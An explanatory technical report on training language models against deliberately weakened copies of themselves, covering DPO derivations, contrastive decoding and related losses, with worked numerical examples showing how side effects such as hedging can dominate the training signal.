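# Training AI models against deliberately weakened copies of themselves

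## What does it mean to train a model against a weakened copy of itself?

Training against a weakened copy is a family of methods for improving language models, including those that also process images. Developers make a worse-performing copy of the model they want to improve and use the difference between the two as a training signal. They can weaken the copy by blurring the picture it is given, giving it a bad instruction or switching off some of its parts. Developers like these methods mainly because nobody has to grade answers.

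Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used one of the simplest versions of this method in *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*. They asked LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images, a question about a picture and kept its answer. Then they asked it the same question about a distorted copy of the picture, which had been flipped, cropped or covered in noise. When the two answers differed, they trained the model to prefer the one it had given for the clean picture, without anyone checking which was right.

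In *Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a photograph of a skier in mid-jump, wearing a blue and yellow jacket. After they shifted the colours, the model described a purple jacket under a purple sky. Training then makes the blue-and-yellow description more likely and the purple one less likely, with the original photograph as the input for both. In their version, the better description also came from a more careful prompt, so the change in colours isn't the only difference between how the two were produced. Distortion can also bring out habits unrelated to the picture. *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that adding noise to the image features made the model drift towards words that are common in its training text.

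In this report, the *full model* is the model being improved, run normally. The *weakened copy* is the same model, or a close relative, in a worse state, and the *handicap* is whatever makes it worse. The *contrast* is any use of the difference between the two. A *side effect* is a change caused by the handicap that is unrelated to correctness, such as shorter answers or a blunter tone.

### Probabilities, losses and rewards

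A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

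Suppose the model assigns "blue" a probability of 0.6 as the next word when given the clean photograph and 0.1 when given the distorted one. The log-ratio, the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, is about 1.8. If "purple" has probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5, its log-ratio is about −3.9. The log-ratio is close to zero for a word that grammar alone determines.

The KL divergence averages such log-ratios over the whole vocabulary:

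$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree and has no upper limit. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, because the average uses that distribution's probabilities. With two possible words, $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.5, 0.5)$, it is 0.37 when $p$ comes first and 0.51 when $q$ does. Developers mostly use it as a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during training.

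In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect good answers and adjust the model's weights to raise the log-probability of each token in them. This loss has no term for bad answers. Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward can use both good and bad answers. In the version that *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from, the model writes several answers to a problem with a known solution, a simple program marks each answer 1 or 0, and the update makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. This requires an answer key and can waste a lot of computation. *Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model has nothing to learn from when all the answers in a group get the same mark, which often happens on very easy or very hard problems.

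### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one *chosen* and one *rejected*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* from an older two-stage procedure. In the older procedure, developers first fitted a separate reward model to human judgements, then used reinforcement learning to raise that reward, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

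The best possible model for this objective has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, and rescale. Solving for $r$ expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When two answers share a prompt, that term cancels. What is left is a loss that needs no reward model:

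$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $h(y)$ is the log-ratio of an answer, the amount by which training has so far raised its log-probability:

$$h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

- $x$ is the prompt, including any image; $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.
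- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$; $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model.
- $\beta$ sets the strength of the tie to the starting model; a larger value holds the model closer.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

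The loss falls as training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with each measured against its starting value. Before the first update, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has the same weight, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) explains. The first update therefore moves the model towards the average chosen answer and away from the average rejected one.

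When the chosen answers are the full model's own samples, training to raise their probability has no effect on average at the start. The model already produces each answer exactly as often as its probabilities dictate, so the updates cancel out (the expected gradient of the log-probability is zero). The initial training signal therefore comes entirely from the weakened copy's rejected answers. Sampling at low temperature or discarding some pairs makes the cancellation inexact, but the weakened copy's answers still provide most of the early signal.

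DPO also controls only how likely the chosen answer is relative to the rejected one. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes runs in which both answers become less likely, but the loss keeps improving because the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The lost probability goes to answers that appear in the data as neither chosen nor rejected. Deng and colleagues guard against this with an extra term that rewards a high probability for the chosen answer.

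### Two choices that define a method

Every method in this family has to settle where the handicap sits and what to do with the contrast.

With the distorted photographs, the handicap is in the input. It can also be in the prompt. Pei and colleagues have the model write an instruction that would make it reason badly on the problem at hand, for instance by playing a careless reasoner. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) put the handicap inside the network. They look for attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) that specialise in copying facts out of a long text, and set their output to zero. The weaker model can also be a smaller one from the same family, which has less capacity, or an earlier checkpoint, which is a saved state of the model from before some stage of training.

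The easiest method to set up uses the contrast between the full model and its weakened copy without changing any weights. At each step of generation, a program compares the two models' next-token probabilities and favours tokens to which the full model gives a higher probability than the weakened copy does. Contrastive decoding does this with a strong "expert" model and a weak "amateur" model. The method requires a second computation for every token generated.

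The other uses change the weights, so the weakened copy is no longer needed after training. A per-token loss gives finer feedback than training pairs, as in DPO, where each answer is judged as a whole. In *Visual Contrastive Self-Distillation*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) run the model on the original image and on a black one of the same size, then train it towards a target that favours the tokens whose probability the real image raised. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to match its own predictions, usually ones made with extra text in the prompt, such as the solution. The contrast can also be used in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues hide, for example, 60% of an image's patches and measure the KL divergence between the model's output with the full image and its output with the masked one. They add a term to the training objective that favours a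 large divergence, and leave the checkable reward unchanged.

| Where the handicap sits | Use of the contrast | Method | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: degraded image | At generation | Visual contrastive decoding | Liang and colleagues |
| Input: distorted image | Training pairs | SeVa | Zhu and colleagues |
| Input: black image | Per-token loss | VCSD | Liang and colleagues |
| Input: masked image | Term in reinforcement learning | PAPO | Wang and colleagues |
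| Prompt: misleading instruction | Training pairs | STIC | Deng and colleagues |
| Prompt: flawed reasoning | Per-token loss | NSD | Pei and colleagues |
| Internals: disabled attention heads | Training pairs | RetMask | Ma and Okazaki |
| Capacity: weaker model | At generation | Contrastive decoding | Liang and colleagues |
| Capacity: smaller model | Training pairs | Smaller-model rejects | *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* |
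| Training: different checkpoints | Per-token loss | Direct-OPD | Liang and colleagues |

### Better on average

Ordinary DPO needs someone to decide which of two answers is better. Zhu and colleagues quote a price of $3,000 for human grades on 10,000 examples. Training against a weakened copy removes this step. Developers choose a handicap that makes the copy's answers worse, so the full model's answers are better on average and can be labeled as preferred without grading. Ma and Okazaki produced 294,000 pairs this way. They compare their method with LongReward, which uses an AI judge to score answers and has a public dataset of 10,000.

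The full model's answers are better only on average, so some pairs rank the wrong answer higher. Suppose the full model answers 70% of questions correctly and the weakened copy 60%, with independent errors. Then 28% of pairs rank a right answer above a wrong one, and 18% do the reverse. In the other 54%, both answers are right or both are wrong, so the ranking carries no information about correctness. In practice, the two models often miss the same questions, which means fewer reversed pairs but more ties. If the weakening also shortens nearly every answer, the data will favor longer answers much more consistently than correct ones.

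Actual pairs look much like this. Zhu and colleagues discarded pairs with identical answers, which removed about half of their 16,000, but their procedure doesn't distinguish corrected errors from changes of wording in the rest. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a model given a low-resolution copy of an image of a skier still got the jump, the blue sky and the blue and yellow clothing right, and was unsure only whether the person was on skis or a snowboard. Training on a pair built from that description would teach the model little about colours, and may mostly teach it to sound more certain.

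Taking rejected answers from a worse model can even harm the model being trained. For comparison, Ma and Okazaki trained two 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 models to prefer their own answers over those of smaller models from other families. The smaller models were presumably worse on average, yet scores on HELMET, a test of work with long documents, fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and document length. On the shortest documents, one model's score fell from 43.73 to 41.96.

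*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also gives a reason to expect little from the whole approach. Its experiments held either the chosen or the rejected answers fixed and varied the quality of the other. The quality of the chosen answers mattered most and limited how good the final model could become. In the simplest weakened-copy methods, the chosen answer is what the model would have written anyway. If the same limit applies here, such training can make a model produce its own good answers more reliably but cannot give it better ones.

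### Earlier forms of the idea

Training on examples of what *not* to write is older than DPO. The work from 2019 to 2022 is now mostly of historical interest, though some of its formulas are still used. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) searched for inputs that drew hostile replies from a dialogue model, then lowered the probability of those replies. This also made common words in the replies less likely in ordinary text, so He and Glass exempted the most frequent words from the penalty. In "i hate you", for example, they penalized only "hate".

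In the same year Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, went after repetition. When their model always picked the likeliest next word, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Beside the usual loss, which raises the correct token, they added one that lowers a set $\mathcal{C}$ of unwanted tokens:

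$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UL}} = -\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $\mathcal{C}$ contains the tokens that have already appeared in it, except the correct next one. The problem with this loss is that it grows without limit as the model becomes more certain of a token. It is about 0.1 at a probability of 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.99. Pei and colleagues, who revived the idea in 2026, argue that it therefore penalises commas and spaces most, and they use a bounded version.

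The closest precedent for the weakened copy is the "anti-model" of Wick, Silverstein and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models*. They fitted a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, to ordinary English and used it to generate text such as "the organization 's desire for pork tends to lock in business". They chose a trigram model because it cannot connect a verb to a distant subject. They then trained a stronger network to model the real sentences and, with a loss of nearly the same form as unlikelihood, to "unmodel" the generated ones. The stronger network's errors on subject–verb agreement fell by up to 46% on the hardest cases. Wick and colleagues also recognized that trigram statistics are often right, so a model trained to avoid them might do worse on plain sentences.

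Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, changed what happens to each unwanted token. Unlikelihood pushes the token down without naming a replacement. The CRINGE loss draws one from the model's own top predictions and compares the two logits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cr}} = \log\bigl(1 + \exp(s^- - s^+)\bigr)$$

where $s^-$ is the logit of the unwanted token and $s^+$ that of the replacement. This equals $-\log\sigma(s^+ - s^-)$, the same logistic comparison that DPO later applied to whole answers, here for a single token and without a reference model. The bad examples came from human annotators, or from a classifier trained on their labels.

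## What does the difference between the two copies measure?

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and hedges in 50% of its answers, with phrases like "it appears that". A developer weakens a copy with a prompt that asks for quick, blunt replies. The copy is right 60% of the time and hedges in 5% of its answers. In both models, a hedged answer is right as often as a plain one. The developer labels the full model's answers as chosen and the copy's as rejected, then trains the full model on these pairs with DPO. These hypothetical numbers are enough to work out what the training rewards.

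### The best scorer of pairs

Write $p_1(y)$ for the probability that the full model gives answer $y$ to a prompt, and $p_0(y)$ for the probability that the copy does, with its handicap in place. Now take a training pair, remove the labels, and try to work out which of its two answers, $a$ or $b$, was the chosen one. Either the full model wrote $a$ and the copy wrote $b$, which has probability $p_1(a)\,p_0(b)$, or the reverse happened, which has probability $p_1(b)\,p_0(a)$. By Bayes' rule:

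$$P(a \text{ chosen}) = \frac{p_1(a)\,p_0(b)}{p_1(a)\,p_0(b) + p_1(b)\,p_0(a)} = \sigma\bigl(s(a) - s(b)\bigr), \qquad s(y) = \log\frac{p_1(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $p_1(a)\,p_0(b)$ gives the second form. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves this result for DPO pairs. No other way of scoring answers predicts the labels as well, except adding the same constant to every score, which leaves the predictions unchanged because they depend only on differences between scores.

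The score $s(y)$ is the log-ratio of the probabilities that the full model and the weakened copy assign to the answer $y$. It measures the evidence that the full model, rather than the copy, wrote the answer. The formula doesn't include correctness, so a right answer gets a higher score only because the full model is right more often than the copy. Similarly, a hedged answer gets a higher score because the full model hedges more often.

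The two features are independent, so their contributions add. Being right contributes $\log(0.8/0.6) = +0.29$ and being wrong contributes $\log(0.2/0.4) = -0.69$. Hedging contributes $\log(0.5/0.05) = +2.30$ and not hedging contributes $-0.64$.

| Answer | Full model | Copy | Score | Target with exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, hedged | 40% | 3% | +2.59 | 86.9% |
| Right, unhedged | 40% | 57% | −0.35 | 4.6% |
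| Wrong, hedged | 10% | 2% | +1.61 | 8.1% |
| Wrong, unhedged | 10% | 38% | −1.34 | 0.4% |

So a wrong hedged answer scores far above a right unhedged one, which matches how such pairs are usually labeled. In 1,000 random pairs, about 57 have a wrong hedged answer chosen over a right unhedged one, and only 8 have the reverse.

### What DPO aims at

DPO predicts the same labels from the model it is training. It gives $a$ the probability $\sigma(\beta[h(a) - h(b)])$ of being the chosen answer, where $h(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the answer's log-probability. The loss is lowest when these predictions match the true probabilities for every pair, which requires $\beta\,h(y) = s(y)$ plus a constant. When training starts from the full model, $h(y) = \log(\pi_\theta(y)/p_1(y))$, and solving for the trained model gives:

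$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; p_1(y)\left(\frac{p_1(y)}{p_0(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The trained model's probabilities should therefore be the full model's probabilities, each multiplied by a power of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, then rescaled to sum to one.

Won and colleagues derive this relation in the other direction, starting from a target and working out which rejected answers would lead DPO to it. They point out that sampling such answers requires already knowing the target. A developer who uses a weakened copy instead chooses a handicap, which determines $p_0$ and therefore the target, whether or not the developer wanted it. Won and colleagues also tested the relation in a small simulation, using a short list of possible outputs in place of text and drawing rejected samples from the distribution given by the formula. DPO converged to the intended target and came closer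 to it than four other preference losses did.

With $\beta = 1$ in the example, the exponent is 1. The ratio multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.67, from a starting point of 4 to 1, so accuracy rises from 80% to 91%. It multiplies the odds of hedging by 19, from a starting point of 1 to 1, so hedging rises from 50% to 95%. Each factor is the ratio of wins to losses in the training pairs. A right answer beats a wrong one in 32% of pairs and loses to one in 12%, while a hedged answer beats an unhedged one in 47.5% and loses to one in 2.5%.

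Right answers without a hedge, which made up 40% of the full model's output, nearly disappear, while wrong hedged answers fall only from 10% to 8%. A developer who measured only accuracy would still call the result a success.

The result also depends on which model the developer trains. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, fine-tune image generators with a related loss that separates real images from generated ones. They start from the model that produced the generated images, which serve as the rejected answers. Their target is $p_0\,(p_1/p_0)^{1/\beta}$, where $p_1$ is now the distribution of real images, and at $\beta = 1$ this equals $p_1$. In the example, training the copy this way would bring it to 80% accuracy and 50% hedging and stop there. Training the full model on the same comparison applies that correction to a model that never had the handicap,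 so it overshoots. This helps only if repeating the step from the copy to the full model improves the full model further.

### The same target in image guidance and contrastive decoding

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Developers often improve the result with guidance, which runs two versions of the model at every step and exaggerates the difference between them. In the most common form, the weaker version doesn't see the text prompt or class label. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, use a smaller, less trained version instead. If $D_1$ and $D_0$ are the two versions' guesses at the clean image, the guided guess is:

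$$D_w = w\,D_1 + (1-w)\,D_0$$

With $w = 1$ this is the better model's guess alone, and a larger $w$ moves the guess further from the weaker model's. A denoiser's guess points in the direction that raises the log-probability of the image fastest. Combining two guesses therefore combines two log-probabilities, and the guided model moves towards $p_1\,(p_1/p_0)^{w-1}$. This is the DPO target with $w-1$ in place of $1/\beta$. Karras and colleagues interpret the extra push much as above, as raising the likelihood that a hypothetical classifier would attribute the image to the better model.

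Contrastive decoding applies the formula to each token. In *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, O'Brien and Lewis (2023) write its next-token distribution as $p_1\,(p_1/p_0)^{\beta}$, where $p_1$ is the expert and $p_0$ the amateur. This expression omits a filter that removes tokens to which the expert assigns low probability. Their $\beta$ is the exponent, so a larger value strengthens the contrast, whereas in DPO a larger $\beta$ weakens it.

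The settings that researchers use imply very different exponents:

| Method | Setting | Exponent | Accuracy in the example | Hedging in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding (O'Brien and Lewis) | $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 87% | 81% |
| Image guidance (Karras and colleagues) | $w = 2.1$ | 1.1 | 92% | 96% |
| DPO (Won and colleagues) | $\beta = 0.2$ | 5 | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

Won and colleagues also trained with $\beta$ as low as 0.02, which means an exponent of 50. Real DPO runs presumably stop far short of such targets.

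The three methods share a formula but produce different outputs. Karras and colleagues warn that guided sampling pushes images towards higher values of the formula at each noise level instead of drawing them from the target distribution. This can oversaturate colours and drop whole types of image. For text, the whole-answer target favours openings after which the two models disagree strongly, because these can lead to very high scores. Contrastive decoding doesn't account for this, because it scores only the next token and rescales the probabilities after each one.

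### The log-ratio as a reward

The target is the starting model multiplied by $\exp(s(y)/\beta)$, which is also the form that the best model takes in DPO's derivation when the reward is $s(y)$. Training on these pairs is therefore equivalent to reinforcement learning in which the reward is the log-ratio of the full model to its copy, with a KL penalty for moving away from the full model.

A DPO-trained model's probabilities define a reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, called the *implicit reward*. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) points out that this reward is a sum over tokens, and that each term is, up to a scaling factor, the contrast used in contrastive decoding. Its experiments with two 3-billion-parameter models found a strong linear correlation between implicit and explicit rewards. However, each ratio compared a model after preference training with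 the same model before it, so the ratio reflected a preference learned from ranked answers. If the comparison is instead with a weakened copy, any preference in the ratio must come from the handicap.

A log-ratio agrees with human judgement more often when one model is much better than the other. *Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu et al., 2024) used $\log(p_{\text{strong}}/p_{\text{weak}})$ to pick the better answer in pairs that humans had already checked. Across 221 combinations of models from the Mistral and Llama families, accuracy rose with the gap between the two models on a separate test of chat quality, and fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, when the gap was close to zero. In models trained through several rounds of DPO, comparing the latest version with the original base model worked better than comparing it with the version just before it, even though the second pair defines DPO's implicit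 reward.

These results suggest the log-ratio is a usable grader, but most of the stronger models had gone through preference training and were better in the ways people tend to prefer. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well the log-ratio works when the weakened copy differs from the full model mainly in tone.

### What the derivation assumes

The formula for the target holds only if the data is unlimited, the network can represent the ratio, and training runs to convergence. In practice, none of these conditions is fully met.

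Won and colleagues assume that the training pairs cover every possible answer. No text dataset comes close to this, so the network has to generalize from the pairs it is trained on. *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) studies a related method, which guides an image model with a separate classifier trained to tell real images from generated ones. It proves that if the classifier overfits its training data, the guided model can end up further from the real images than the unguided one.

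Limited capacity probably reduces a network's ability to detect correctness more than its ability to detect side effects. A network can detect a hedge from a few words that look the same in every answer, but it may need to solve the problem to detect an error. The 99.8% accuracy in the table above is based on the assumption that the network can score right and wrong answers differently on every question, which is close to assuming that it already knows the answers.

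Training also rarely converges. Zheng and colleagues found that their loss gave useful updates early on but did not bring the model all the way to the target distribution. They started each new round from the best version of the previous one.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured where the probability goes when DPO trains a model on ordinary preference data. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, the gap between chosen and rejected answers grew by 14.45 log units, even though the chosen answers became less likely by 11.90. Unrelated answers also became less likely, by 27.55. The probability moved to outputs that the model was already most likely to produce. A growing gap is therefore weak evidence that the model is approaching the target.

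When the chosen answers are the full model's own samples, any change to the model's distribution lowers their average log-probability, because the distribution that produced the samples gives them the highest average. In the example, moving to the target with exponent 1 lowers it by 0.89. This fall doesn't mean that training has failed, but it also can't show whether the model has changed for the better.

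### When side effects crowd out correctness

The KL divergence between the full model and its copy is the average score of the full model's answers. In the example it is 0.92, of which 0.83 comes from hedging and 0.09 from correctness. By this measure, hedging accounts for 90% of the difference between the two models, even though the copy makes twice as many mistakes as the full model.

A wrong answer with the side effect scores above a right answer without it whenever the side effect has the larger odds factor. Here the factor is 19 for hedging and 2.67 for being right, so a wrong answer that hedges scores above a right answer that doesn't. If the blunt prompt had been milder, so that the copy hedged in more than 27% of its answers, the right answer would have scored higher.

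With independent features and ideal training, the model would still learn everything the pairs contain about correctness. Hedging would not get in the way. In a real run, though, the side effect also slows down learning about correctness, because of a weight that DPO places on each pair. The gradient for a pair is proportional to

$$\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,h(y_l) - h(y_w)\,]\bigr)$$

with $y_w$ chosen and $y_l$ rejected, as before. This weight comes from differentiating the loss, and it is largest for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without it could cause the model to degenerate. The weight is 0.5 before the first update and shrinks as the model learns to separate the two answers.

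In the example, a model that has learned only about hedging separates a hedged chosen answer from an unhedged rejected one by $2.30 + 0.64 = 2.94$. This reduces the pair's weight to $\sigma(-2.94) = 0.05$, a tenth of its starting value. If one answer is also right and the other wrong, the model now learns a tenth as much from that difference, because it can already predict the label from the hedge.

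Half of the pairs keep their weight of 0.5 because both answers hedge or neither does. The average weight over all pairs falls to 0.30, so learning about correctness slows by about 40%. The slowdown is much worse when the side effect is nearly universal. If the full model hedged in 95% of its answers instead of 50%, the average weight would fall to 0.05, and learning about correctness would slow to about a tenth of its original speed.

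Long answers make this more likely, because the log-ratio adds up over tokens. A slight difference in tone that adds 0.03 per token adds 3 over a hundred tokens, about as much as the hedge, while correctness may depend on a single number or name. Lowering $\beta$ delays the effect, since at $\beta = 0.1$ the log-ratios have to move ten times as far before the weight drops to 0.05. But it also raises the exponent to 10, which moves the target further towards hedging.

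There is also evidence that DPO learns the more obvious differences first. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, trained the last layer of Llama-2-7B to answer yes or no according to whether a statement fit a given persona. The loss fell faster for personas whose two kinds of statement were further apart in the model's internal representation. When they trained two personas at once, the one with higher priority under their theory improved faster. They measured the distance between prompts, whereas the hedging example compares answers, but the same reasoning about the first update applies. The two models' hedging rates differ by 45 percentage points and their accuracy by 20, so in a simple scorer with one weight per feature, the first step moves the hedging weight more than twice as far as the accuracy weight.

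A similar problem arises in structured outputs such as JSON, a text format for data. *TAB-PO* (2026) uses "gradient dilution" to describe how DPO spreads its updates over both the tokens that express the decision and those that only provide formatting or field names.

### Errors that both models make

If the full model and its weakened copy give the same wrong answer equally often, the log-ratio for that answer is $\log 1 = 0$, so the comparison provides no evidence against it, however bad the error is.

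In the example, ignoring hedging, the full model answers wrongly 20% of the time. If half of these errors repeat a common misconception and half are careless slips, each kind makes up 10% of its answers. The blunt prompt makes the copy more careless but doesn't change what it has learned, so slips rise to 30% of the copy's answers while the misconception stays at 10%. Training with exponent 1 reduces the full model's slips from 10% to 2.8%. The misconception falls only to 8.3%, and only because right answers gain probability at the expense of everything else. Its share of the model's errors rises from half to three quarters.

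If both models always get a question wrong, nothing changes, whatever the exponent. The target multiplies the full model's probabilities, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. This fits O'Brien and Lewis's conjecture that contrastive decoding amplifies skills the expert has learned better than the amateur, and so can't help with tasks well beyond the expert. They found that it did not help on a benchmark of hard mathematics problems.

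Words that both answers begin with also drop out of the gradient, because raising their probability in one answer and lowering it in the other cancel exactly. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries in DPO's gradient vectors were close to zero, compared with 4–20% in supervised fine-tuning, where nothing cancels. *TAB-PO* points out that if the model gives a low probability to a correct token that appears in both answers before they diverge, DPO has no direct way to raise it. For the same reason, DPO has no direct way to lower the probability of a wrong token there.

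An error that the full model makes *more* often than the copy is worse still, because its log-ratio is positive and training reinforces it. Suppose the full model overthinks an easy question and gets it wrong 20% of the time, while the blunt copy gets it wrong 10%. With exponent 1, the trained model would get it wrong 36% of the time.

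## What does contrastive decoding gain from an amateur model, and can the gain be trained in?

A language model that always picks the most likely next token soon starts to repeat itself. If it instead samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, one unlucky draw can send the text off topic. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) observed in *Contrastive Decoding* that both problems are worse in small models than in large ones. They therefore scored each candidate token by the log-ratio of its probability under a large expert model to its probability under a small amateur model. They also applied a plausibility cutoff, which kept only tokens whose probability under the expert was at least a fraction $\alpha = 0.1$ of the top token's.

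### Why the score needs a cutoff

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only four tokens, one of them a stray piece of computer code.

| Token | Expert | Amateur | Score | Passes the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 48% | 73% | −0.42 | yes |
| Canberra | 42% | 7% | +1.79 | yes |
| located | 9.99% | 20% | −0.69 | yes |
| println | 0.01% | 0.0001% | +4.61 | no |

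The expert alone would write "Sydney". Using the score alone would select the code fragment, because the expert gives it a hundred times the amateur's tiny probability. The cutoff removes every token with a probability below 4.8% under the expert, and "Canberra" has the highest score among those left.

Li and colleagues found a real case of this. At one point in their text, the token "NetMessage" had the highest score, 10.6, although the expert gave it a probability of about three in a billion. When they removed the cutoff, the text's score on MAUVE, which measures how closely machine text resembles human text, dropped from 0.92 to 0.01.

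The cutoff also protects easy tokens. After "unic", both models give about 99% to the token that completes "unicorn", so its contrastive score is almost zero. Without the cutoff, many bad continuations would score higher. The cutoff removes them because no other token reaches a tenth of that 99% probability.

This protection is incomplete, and the original score is risky wherever the amateur is already good. Suppose the expert assigns 80% probability to the right answer and 10% to a wrong one, while the amateur assigns them 85% and 5%. Both answers pass the cutoff. The right one scores −0.06 and the wrong one +0.69, so the method chooses the wrong answer even though both models gave the right one a much higher probability.

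### The original experiments

Li and colleagues paired OPT-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, with OPT-125M, which has about a hundredth as many, and GPT-2 XL with GPT-2 small. They further weakened the amateur by showing it only the last token of the prompt, but this made little difference. Raters preferred the version with the shortened prompt for coherence in 42% of comparisons and the version with the full prompt in 40%.

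The models continued the first 32 words of news stories, Wikipedia articles and fiction. Human raters compared the contrastive continuations with ones from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws at random from the most likely tokens. For GPT-2 XL's continuations of Wikipedia articles, they found the contrastive version more coherent in 71% of comparisons and the nucleus version in 20%. With the larger OPT-13B, the figures were 56% and 24%. The advantage in fluency was smaller, and for GPT-2 XL's fiction the raters preferred nucleus sampling, 49% to 40%.

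The score here mostly detects repetition. On Wikipedia text, Li and colleagues measured an average score per token of 0.21 for repetitive text, 0.59 for ordinary model samples and 0.62 for human writing, so the score barely separates human writing from the ordinary samples. Plain probability does much worse, since it ranks the repetitive text highest.

A wider size gap between the expert and the amateur gave better text. Using the same model for both gave repetitive text, and an amateur larger than the expert made the output worse. An amateur can also be too weak. With a trigram model as the amateur, MAUVE reached only 0.73, which Li and colleagues attributed to the trigram model making different mistakes from the expert. Wick and colleagues' trigram "anti-model" had worked because they wanted to remove one particular error that trigram models make, in subject–verb agreement.

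Contrastive decoding also failed at summarisation. With a small summarisation model as the amateur, its summaries scored lower than those from an ordinary search for the most likely text. Li and colleagues explain that the most likely outputs of both summarisation models are already good, so penalising text that the small model makes likely removes good text.

### From fluent text to reasoning

O'Brien and Lewis tried contrastive decoding on problems with right answers. Their score, given earlier in probabilities, is $(1+\beta)\,s_{\text{exp}} - \beta\,s_{\text{ama}}$ in the two models' logits, which keeps the expert's own probability in the result. At $\beta = 0.5$, "Canberra" in the example above gets 69% and the code fragment 0.07%, even without a cutoff. In the case where both models favoured the right answer, that answer keeps about 76%. This probably explains why O'Brien and Lewis found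 the exact cutoff unimportant as long as $\beta$ stayed below 1.

Their main expert was LLaMA-65B, a 2023 model without instruction tuning, and their amateur had 1.5 billion parameters. With $\beta = 0.5$, the accuracies in percent were:

| Test | Expert alone | With contrast |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths in words) | 51.0 | 56.8 |
| ASDiv (maths in words) | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| SVAMP (maths in words) | 69.1 | 67.8 |
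| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 84.2 | 87.4 |
| StrategyQA (commonsense, several steps) | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| OpenBookQA (factual recall) | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 72.2 | 69.9 |
| Bare multiplication and subtraction | 58.4 | 57.6 |

With the 30-billion-parameter expert, the gain on GSM8K grew to 8 points, but the score on CommonsenseQA fell by 3.6 points. Too strong a contrast, at $\beta = 1$, lowered the 65B model's GSM8K score to 44.6, well below its score with no contrast. A fully trained 7B amateur also lowered the score slightly, to 49.9.

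To find out where the gain came from, O'Brien and Lewis read the answers to 100 GSM8K problems. With contrastive decoding, missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21, while arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8. These small differences could easily be due to chance. The test on bare arithmetic is better evidence that the contrast doesn't improve calculation, since accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly at every model size.

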